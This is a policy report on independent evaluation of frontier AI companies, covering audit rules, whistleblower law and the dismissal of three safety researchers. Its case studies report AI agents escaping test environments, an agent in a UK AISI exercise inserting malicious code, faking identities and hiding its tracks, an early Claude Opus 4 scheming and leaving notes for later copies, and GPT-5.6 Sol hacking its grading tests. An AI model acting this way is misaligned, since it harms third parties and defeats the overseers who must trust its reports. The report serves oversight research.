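Internal auditors would work alongside the evaluators. In the model Schuett uses, managers who build and release products are responsible for the risks, specialists such as risk officers advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. At an AI company, the auditors might compare the raw test results with the summary sent to the chief executive, or check whether the evaluators tested the version that the company released. Schuett adds that the audit team could receive whistleblowers' complaints.

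Anthropic commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. The review checks whether the company followed the main steps of its policy, not whether its conclusions were right, so it would detect a missing report more easily than one with complacent conclusions.

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. That last condition is hard to meet in AI, where few people understand both auditing and frontier models. Capture is also a risk in ordinary companies. For *The Politics of Internal Auditing*, Miller and Rittenberg (2015) surveyed nearly 500 chief auditors in North America, and 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or change an important finding. These auditors already had the reporting lines that Schuett recommends, or something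 close to them. The survey doesn't show how many complied, and auditors who don't report to the board might have faced more pressure.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang helped run the programme that produces safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

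OpenAI said that three safety researchers it had dismissed mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that information had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the specific violations and did not connect them with METR.

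The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and from one another:

| Researcher | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job and that he tried to follow policies the company was still writing. |
| Wang | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes. |
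| Balesni | He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that senior people at OpenAI supported this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its short-term interests. |

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's account that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story about less readable models to The Information. They also said that nobody had raised with them a rumoured allegation about a shared board-level memo, so they had had no chance to answer it.

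The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives secrets to outsiders without permission, even trustworthy ones, and it may have legal reasons to withhold details about former staff. But OpenAI had invited METR, so the dispute over Korbak is about what he was authorised to share. If he is right that the rules were still changing, he could hardly have known where the limit was.

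The dismissals may make other staff wary of talking to outside evaluators, whichever account is true. They saw the person who dealt with an outside evaluator lose his job, and they don't know which conversation led to it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI partly does this in its later pilot with Apollo Research, by approving particular employees in advance.

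They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to stop working with METR. OpenAI did not, and in November it announced METR as one of four assessors, although with narrower access than Sam Altman had promised.

The letter went to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. An earlier case suggests that writing to directors can be risky for current employees. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that human resources had earlier given him a formal warning for sharing a memo about security with the board. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. If his account of the warning is accurate, the company punished him for using the channel that a board-level safety body depends on.

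### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that fits most internal evaluators. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

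If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their directors and officers about the reports every quarter. This makes reporting to the board a legal duty, but only for this kind of report.

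An employee's whistleblower protection depends on whom they tell. The rules are somewhat different in the European Union, where a 2019 directive protects people who learn through their work of breaches of listed EU laws and report them. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| Recipient | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | Protected | Protected through the company's reporting channel |
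| Public authority | California's attorney general or a federal authority | Designated national and EU authorities |
| Outside evaluator such as METR | Not listed | Generally not, unless it runs the company's reporting channel |
| Press or public | Not listed | Protected in limited cases, such as imminent danger or an authority's failure to act in time |

SB 53 would therefore protect an OpenAI employee for giving the attorney general confidential evidence of a catastrophic danger, but not for giving the same evidence to METR. Balesni's discussions with directors might be protected, but only if he was reporting a danger or violation of the kind the law covers, and the public accounts don't show that he was. Wang's dispute over email access doesn't concern a report.

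The catastrophic-risk threshold also excludes many adverse findings. A finding that a model helps with ordinary fraud would probably fall short of it, and so might a worrying result that the tester can't yet explain. An employee could still have a claim if the developer published a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, since SB 53 forbids that. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of other legal violations, but many of the problems that worry evaluators are not illegal.

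The EU directive covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, while SB 53 covers only employees. But the directive protects only reports of breaches, so it doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that the AI Act permits. A researcher employed in San Francisco would also probably struggle to rely on it, and Google DeepMind's staff in London are covered by separate British law.

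In 2024 current and former employees of AI companies used their "Right to Warn" letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, to ask companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. This is closer to what an evaluator would need in order to contact METR. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, both of which are inside the company. Anthropic has gone a little further by promising not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff raising safety concerns in public, but that does not amount to permission to disclose confidential evidence.

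### Early access, continuous testing and repairs

Internal teams can test a model during training, before it is ready to send to outsiders. At that stage, a change to the training data may remove a fault that would be harder to fix later. Internal teams can also repeat the same test every week and look for the cause of a result. Korbak, for example, had worked on why the reasoning of one class of OpenAI models had become harder to monitor. An outsider who tested only the finished model could have measured the change but would have had trouble finding its cause.

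Having an evaluation team inside a company does not guarantee that the company will notice problems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are right, OpenAI had the access it needed and was either too inattentive or unwilling to use it.

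Outsiders may also be better at some kinds of testing. Once models become capable enough, Anthropic plans to improve its own red team until it finds more ways round the company's safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. This goal suggests that the company's staff do not yet find more than the outsiders do.

The main advantage of an internal team is that it can get faults fixed. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finding a dangerous behaviour, an 80% chance of convincing the people in charge that the problem is real, and a 60% chance of then getting it fixed before release. Its overall chance of getting a fix is 43%. An outsider with a 30% chance of finding the behaviour, a 90% chance of reporting it and an 80% chance that publicity forces a fix has an overall chance of only 22%. But if a launch deadline halves the internal team's chance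 at the last step, from 60% to 30%, its overall chance also falls to 22%.

An outside check can make a release deadline less dangerous, because executives have less to gain from releasing a faulty model if they expect someone else to find the fault. Some newer assessments work this way. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's tests detect deception. Checking the internal team's work takes far fewer people than repeating it, and it gives the team a reason to record results that their managers would prefer to ignore.

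## How laws and standards define an independent evaluator

Illinois was the third US state to regulate large AI developers' safety practices, after California and New York. Its law went further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and Connecticut have set up schemes for approving evaluators but don't require developers to use them. A bill in Congress would set up an approval scheme and require developers to use approved evaluators. In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to external evaluation.

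| Rule | Who must be evaluated | Who approves the evaluator | Who picks and pays it | Who receives the report | If it loses its independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Developer | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | No stated consequence for the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | State agency | Whoever hires it | Left to contract | Agency can suspend or end its designation |
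| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Nobody vets auditors, but they must register | Whoever hires it | Company audited | Agency can remove it from the register |
| FRONTIER Act, top tier (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Commerce Department | Developer | Developer and Commerce, simultaneously | Commerce must revoke its licence |
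| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | Nobody | Developer | EU AI Office, where a report is available | No stated consequence for the evaluator |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, requires audits from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's main section, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. Because the developer writes the framework, the auditor mostly checks whether the company kept its own commitments. For example, if the developer committed to a test for biological risk in its framework but skipped it, the auditor should report the omission. The act does not require the auditor to test the model.

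To protect the auditor's independence, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its results. Kalkar and colleagues summarise this as a requirement to be "financially independent", but the text is narrower. It expressly allows fees, so an auditor that earned nine-tenths of its income from one developer could still qualify. The auditor must also list its staff's conflicts of interest in its report, although this does not remove them.

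The Illinois act gives the auditor a legal right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can forbid the auditor to take notes or copies, make it read documents on the premises, and bind it to confidentiality. The developer then redacts the auditor's report, describes and justifies the cuts, and publishes the rest within 30 days. The state's attorney general, who enforces the act, can ask for the report but gets only a redacted version. A developer could therefore cut a damaging passage as a trade secret, and the attorney general would see only the stated reason for the cut. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general read the full audit report on request, according to LegiPlex.

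A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the act covers, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

The act also lets the developer hire a different auditor each year. A US public company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the departing auditor, who can dispute the company's account. Illinois has no such rule, so an AI developer could replace a critical auditor without explanation.

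### California and Connecticut

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating IVOs by January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant is operationally and managerially independent of the company it assesses, and whether it reaches its conclusions free of that company's control. The EU's Code uses very similar wording but also rules out financial dependence. California asks only that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgement, and it lets the assessed company pay market rates.

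Developers do not have to hire an IVO, but the law gives them a modest incentive to do so. A court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. This encourages companies to seek an audit, and even more to seek a favourable one. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on its findings. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so some developers will help write the criteria for their own evaluators.

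The second law regulates anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. From January 2029, nobody may sell such an audit without joining a public register. Registration involves no test of competence, but the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the most detailed independence rules of any of these laws:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
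- It may not audit a system or process that it helped to design or run.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while working on the audit.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matters under audit.

Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final text drops this rule, so an auditor can start discussing a job with the company the day after signing the audit. The studies of credit analysts and patent examiners suggest that the prospect of such a job can influence decisions well before anyone makes an offer.

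The auditor must describe any gaps in its access, but gives its report only to the audited company. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to contest the decision or correct the fault. Licensed accountants are largely exempt if they follow their profession's rules. The law probably does not cover much of what METR or Apollo Research does, since testing whether a model deceives its users is different from auditing a company's compliance.

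Connecticut's governor signed a bill for a smaller scheme on 2 June 2026 (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification bodies for a pilot, and a university policy institute must evaluate the results and make recommendations (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026). Companies take part voluntarily and can use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. The pilot covers AI systems in use, and the state sets the standards for judging them, so neither the company nor the evaluator decides what counts as an acceptable risk.

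### The federal bill

Jay Obernolte and co-sponsors from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is separate from his bill on CAISI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If passed, it would override much of what the states have done. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois act among the state laws targeted by the bill's pre-emption clause.

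The bill would require two kinds of outside check. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit, under terms copied almost word for word from Illinois. The largest, roughly five companies according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess them continuously. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the company had followed its own framework.

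Several provisions for IVOs are stronger than anything now in force. An IVO could demand access to staff and systems as well as documents. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, as the IEEE annex on software verification recommends. It would have to describe any limits on its access and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model. Developers that broke the rules would face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

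Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a change compromised the IVO's independence, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. The second ground would not apply if the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives evaluators a financial reason to report. In the earlier fee model, reporting had an expected cost of $2.4 million and silence $1 million. If exposure cost the evaluator a licence worth $30 million in future business, on top of the $20 million penalty, the expected cost of silence would be 5% × $50 million = $2.5 million, slightly more than that of reporting. The same rule might encourage an IVO to list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which would make the serious ones harder to pick out.

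The independence test is strict but vague. An applicant must have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", not just from the developer it assesses. Yet with about five compulsory clients, a specialist IVO would earn most of its income from that industry. No such specialist could qualify if the department's regulations treated assessment fees as dependence, but if they ignored fees, the test would not cover the conflict of interest that DeAngelo described.

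The licensing official would have no more job security than the heads of today's institutes. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the bill creates this post, an under secretary for AI security, in one line of its definitions and lets the commerce secretary fill it. The bill sets no term for the post. A secretary who wanted to help a developer could therefore put pressure on the person who licenses its evaluator. As one safeguard, the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry.

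### Europe's Code and the voluntary standards

The European Commission published its Code of Practice in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator, but they must explain why to the AI Office. Few evaluators exist, so a search could realistically fail, but the developer decides who is suitable.

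The Code is unusual in limiting a developer's power over publication. Signatories promise to give some independent researchers free access to their models after release and not to retaliate against those who follow a disclosure procedure. That procedure normally lets a developer delay publication by no more than 30 working days. The limit does not help evaluators who test a model before release under a separate contract, where developers have had the most control over publication.

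AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. It covers more of the evaluator's working conditions than Illinois law does, but nobody licenses or inspects the organisations that adopt it. In negotiations, an evaluator can point out that its competitors have accepted the same conditions, but the developer can still hire an evaluator that hasn't accepted them.

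*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest it can rule out significant deception by the company. The first level corresponds to the best current practice, the second is a near-term goal for leading developers, and the third and fourth are not yet technically feasible. The levels mostly concern functional independence, because an auditor moves up by gaining access and relying less on the company's account, so one with no conflicts of interest could still remain at the first level.

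The White House accord is less demanding for developers. If OpenAI's four pilots fulfil it, as the company says, a developer can comply while choosing its own assessors, deciding what access to give them and requesting redactions.

### Money, selection and publication

These rules concentrate on finance and conflicts of interest. Four hypothetical evaluators illustrate how differently the tests apply.

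| Evaluator | Illinois | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 90% of its income auditing one developer | Allowed | Probably allowed | Depends on the regulations |
| Also earns money installing the developer's models for other companies | Unclear whether this is a "financial interest" | Probably barred | Hard to reconcile with independence from the industry |
| Loses its lead auditor to the developer a week after reporting | Allowed | Allowed if talks began after the audit | Depends on the regulations |
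| Had its last critical report followed by dismissal, and now hopes to be rehired | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

The last evaluator has the strongest motive to be lenient, and none of the three tests clearly excludes it. All of these rules let the company being assessed choose its evaluator, and none uses the random assignment or pooled funding that the evidence from Gujarat and Italy supports.

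Legislation partly covers access. Illinois gives auditors a right to materials, and the federal bill would add access to people and systems. But a legal right helps only if someone can settle disputes over what is "reasonably necessary" before a model is released. In Illinois, an auditor and a developer who disagree have only the courts or their contract. Kalkar and colleagues propose a neutral arbitration authority with binding powers. They also want evaluators to be able to formally conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding it.

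The American laws do not give the evaluator a right to publish. Kalkar and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure, in which the developer and the oversight body would get everything and the public would get a structured statement of the scope, result and limitations. Illinois gives the public more text than this proposal would, but gives the state less. The federal bill is inconsistent, because one clause gives officials a redacted copy of the annual audit while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

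### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

US financial auditors already had rules on conflicts of interest before Enron collapsed, and they mostly policed one another through peer review. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed that in several ways:

- A committee of directors, none of them company executives, appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. Previously, the executives whose accounts were under audit often made these decisions in practice.
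- An auditor may not sell the client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial systems.
- Company officers and directors may not coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor.
- Audit firms must register with a new regulator, the PCAOB, which inspects their work and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and most others at least once every three years.

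California's register resembles the last of these on paper, but its agency acts on complaints and has no duty to inspect anyone. Illinois has no register at all. Inspections matter because they can show whether an auditor followed up a warning sign. PCAOB inspectors choose particular audits and read the working papers. The board reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones. Even so, these deficiencies occurred at firms that were registered, met detailed independence rules and knew they could be inspected.

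*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) examines whether exposure to inspection changes what auditors report. Foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States must follow American rules, but some countries refused to admit inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. The auditors exposed to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences were absent before the inspections began.

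This is the closest available evidence on overseeing evaluators, because both groups of auditors had the same formal duties but inspectors could check the work of only one. Countries that admitted inspectors may also have tightened their own supervision at about the same time, which would exaggerate the effect of inspection. The auditors' warnings may have become more frequent without becoming more accurate, although the fall in earnings manipulation suggests that the audits improved.

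Inspection also drove firms out of the market. DeFond and Lennox's *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms were of lower quality on average, and their former clients were more likely to be warned by their next auditor that they might not survive. Hundreds of audit firms and thousands of clients remained, but AI has so few evaluators that losing even two weak ones might leave nobody to do a particular test.

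The body that oversees evaluators also needs protection from conflicts of interest. Between 2015 and 2017, former staff of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff used the lists to improve their working papers before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating in training exams. A regulator of AI evaluators would recruit from an even smaller pool, so its staff would need cooling-off rules.

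### Writing rules before the methods mature

Critics object that an evaluator can meet every formal requirement and still produce a poor result, because there is no agreed way to measure what matters. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety has few of either. According to the California Assembly's *AB 1405* analysis, the software industry's main lobby group warned in 2025 that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were expensive, though it did not oppose the bill.

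Evaluators' own results support the objection. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours when METR excluded cases in which the model had exploited a shortcut. In a UK AISI test of hacking ability, giving models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance by up to 59%, and they were still improving at the limit. Two evaluators with no conflicts of interest could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model, and readers could not use a certificate of independence to decide which to believe.

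A licence could make matters worse by encouraging trust in weak tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could license an IVO only after finding every part of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses have acceptable safeguards. The bill defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If nobody can yet achieve the two highest assurance levels, an official could not honestly make that finding with much confidence, and the department would have to either license nobody or treat the finding as a formality.

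Supporters reply that governments can introduce designation in stages. Connecticut is limiting its pilot to five bodies and evaluating it before deciding what to do next. California will publish criteria first, leave their use voluntary and revise them as methods improve. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers it covers to hire an IVO only from a year after Commerce first licensed one able to take on the work. An IVO would also lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that this approach uses specialists' expertise and competition between them, while Commerce sets the entry requirements and intervenes only when a risk is imminent.

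Staging would let a Commerce secretary who opposed the scheme stop it without asking Congress to repeal anything, because the duty to hire an IVO would never begin if Commerce licensed none. A fixed start date would prevent this, provided the law also specified what developers must do if too few evaluators were ready. In that case, the EU Code lets the developer proceed but requires it to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

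The objection is also much stronger against rules on testing methods than against rules on independence. The law can stop a developer from choosing its own evaluator, require a reason when it replaces one, and require that the unredacted report go to a regulator, even without a settled way of measuring deception. Those rules could take effect now, and requirements for particular tests could follow once methods improve.

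## What each kind of evaluator has reported when results were bad

US law gives evaluators no right to publish, and ministers decide what UK AISI can release. The public record therefore includes only the adverse findings that an evaluator or its host chose to publish and that nobody blocked.

A published finding is evidence of independence only if someone with power over the evaluator would have preferred to hide it, because independent and captive evaluators alike will publish findings their hosts welcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent evaluator publishes 80% of the findings its host dislikes and a captive one publishes 20%. A reader who initially thought an evaluator was equally likely to be either kind should be 80% confident that it is independent after it publishes one such finding.

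### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. UK AISI published its own results six days later in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks that involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

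AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. An opinion article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, nevertheless described AISI as warning that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". A month later, a newer version of Mythos finished the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

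Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach to AI after Anthropic's announcement, so any separate effect of AISI's tests is hard to identify. Anthropic also had little reason to object to the tests. Sceptics had accused it of exaggerating, according to Epoch AI, and AISI's results supported much of what it had said. AISI showed that it can test and publish quickly, but the case is little evidence of how it would handle a result that a developer wanted to hide.

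CEPA reports that in 2025 AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. Reporting privately to the developer was enough in this case because OpenAI was willing to act.

### The accident in AISI's own tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) contains an adverse finding about the institute itself. In July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

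In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

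Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not fully independent of one another, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. OpenAI (2026) explains that its model had used an access token that the other company's agent had left in public.

AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert on 28 July. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day, according to Cyber Daily. OpenAI therefore had little time to influence what AISI wrote.

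The disclosure was embarrassing for AISI, which admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. But AISI would have struggled to keep the incident secret, because GitHub, which hosts the software project, had to help clean up. AISI also had less reason to fear being singled out, because OpenAI had acknowledged its models' role in the Hugging Face incident on 27 July, according to Paubox (2026).

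AISI presented the episode as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That description is generous to AISI, because general security monitoring detected the behaviour three days after it began on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' tools. An evaluator that wanted to advertise the models would have little need to admit such weak controls, although evidence that models are dangerous helps justify AISI's existence.

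AISI paused the related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It gave no date for resuming, but its list of posts shows that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 28 September. In simulations, that model attempted unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Within about two months of discovering a new kind of behaviour by accident, AISI had therefore measured it in another model. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work still to do, and on 23 October it examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It also said it intended to have METR review the incident.

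### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Executive Gov. CAISI has published only a few, mostly of Chinese models. In its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, it found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when evaluators used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

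CAISI continued to publish some findings about Chinese models after the June pause. In July, it and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The assessment also found that the model was less capable at hacking than the leading American models, a result the administration would have welcomed.

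CAISI does not treat foreign and domestic developers the same way when it publishes findings, but politics may not be the only reason. Anyone can download the Chinese models it has reported on, so CAISI can test them without an agreement with their developers and without learning trade secrets. American developers give CAISI unreleased models under agreements, often with safeguards removed, and the law restricts what federal staff can disclose. It would be fairer to compare CAISI's reporting on Chinese models with its reporting on American models that anyone can download.

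Congress also rewards findings about China. Senator Budd's letter defending CAISI cites only its DeepSeek reports as examples of its published work, and three of Khanna's four questions to the commerce secretary concern Chinese models. But Khanna cites reports that CAISI has stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told CAISI to study both. A wish to protect American companies cannot explain that change.

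UK AISI publishes findings about named American models, but their developers are foreign to a British institute. Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London, would be a better test of whether AISI publishes such findings about a developer in its own country. Several posts on AISI's list up to late October 2026 name Anthropic and OpenAI models in their titles or summaries, but none names a Gemini model. Google's terms of access or release timing could explain the difference, and AISI's studies of several models at once may include Gemini.

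### Apollo Research and an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, either inside the company or to the public, because Apollo found that it schemed and deceived too often in the tests. The model had tried to write self-spreading software, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

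Anthropic published the advice in its system card on 22 May 2025, the day it released the finished model. It blamed the behaviour partly on a training dataset that it had mistakenly left out, and concluded that the released version was much better. The public learned of the problem and the repair only at launch, so nobody outside the company could question the repair beforehand.

The case shows that a developer may publish an outside evaluator's blunt advice against releasing a version of its model. But publishing was probably less damaging to Anthropic because the advice concerned a version the company no longer planned to sell. A recommendation to withhold the finished model would have been a harder test of its willingness to publish.

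### METR and a model that cheated

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and that it normally counts cheating as failure.

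METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. For example, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. METR (2026) gives three estimates of its time horizon:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
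| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

This choice can change the estimate substantially. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if METR discards those attempts. The estimated time horizon is therefore below 20 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two. Discarding attempts also leaves fewer long tasks in the data, which widens the confidence interval.

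METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR had to rely more on the developer's evidence because its own test had failed.

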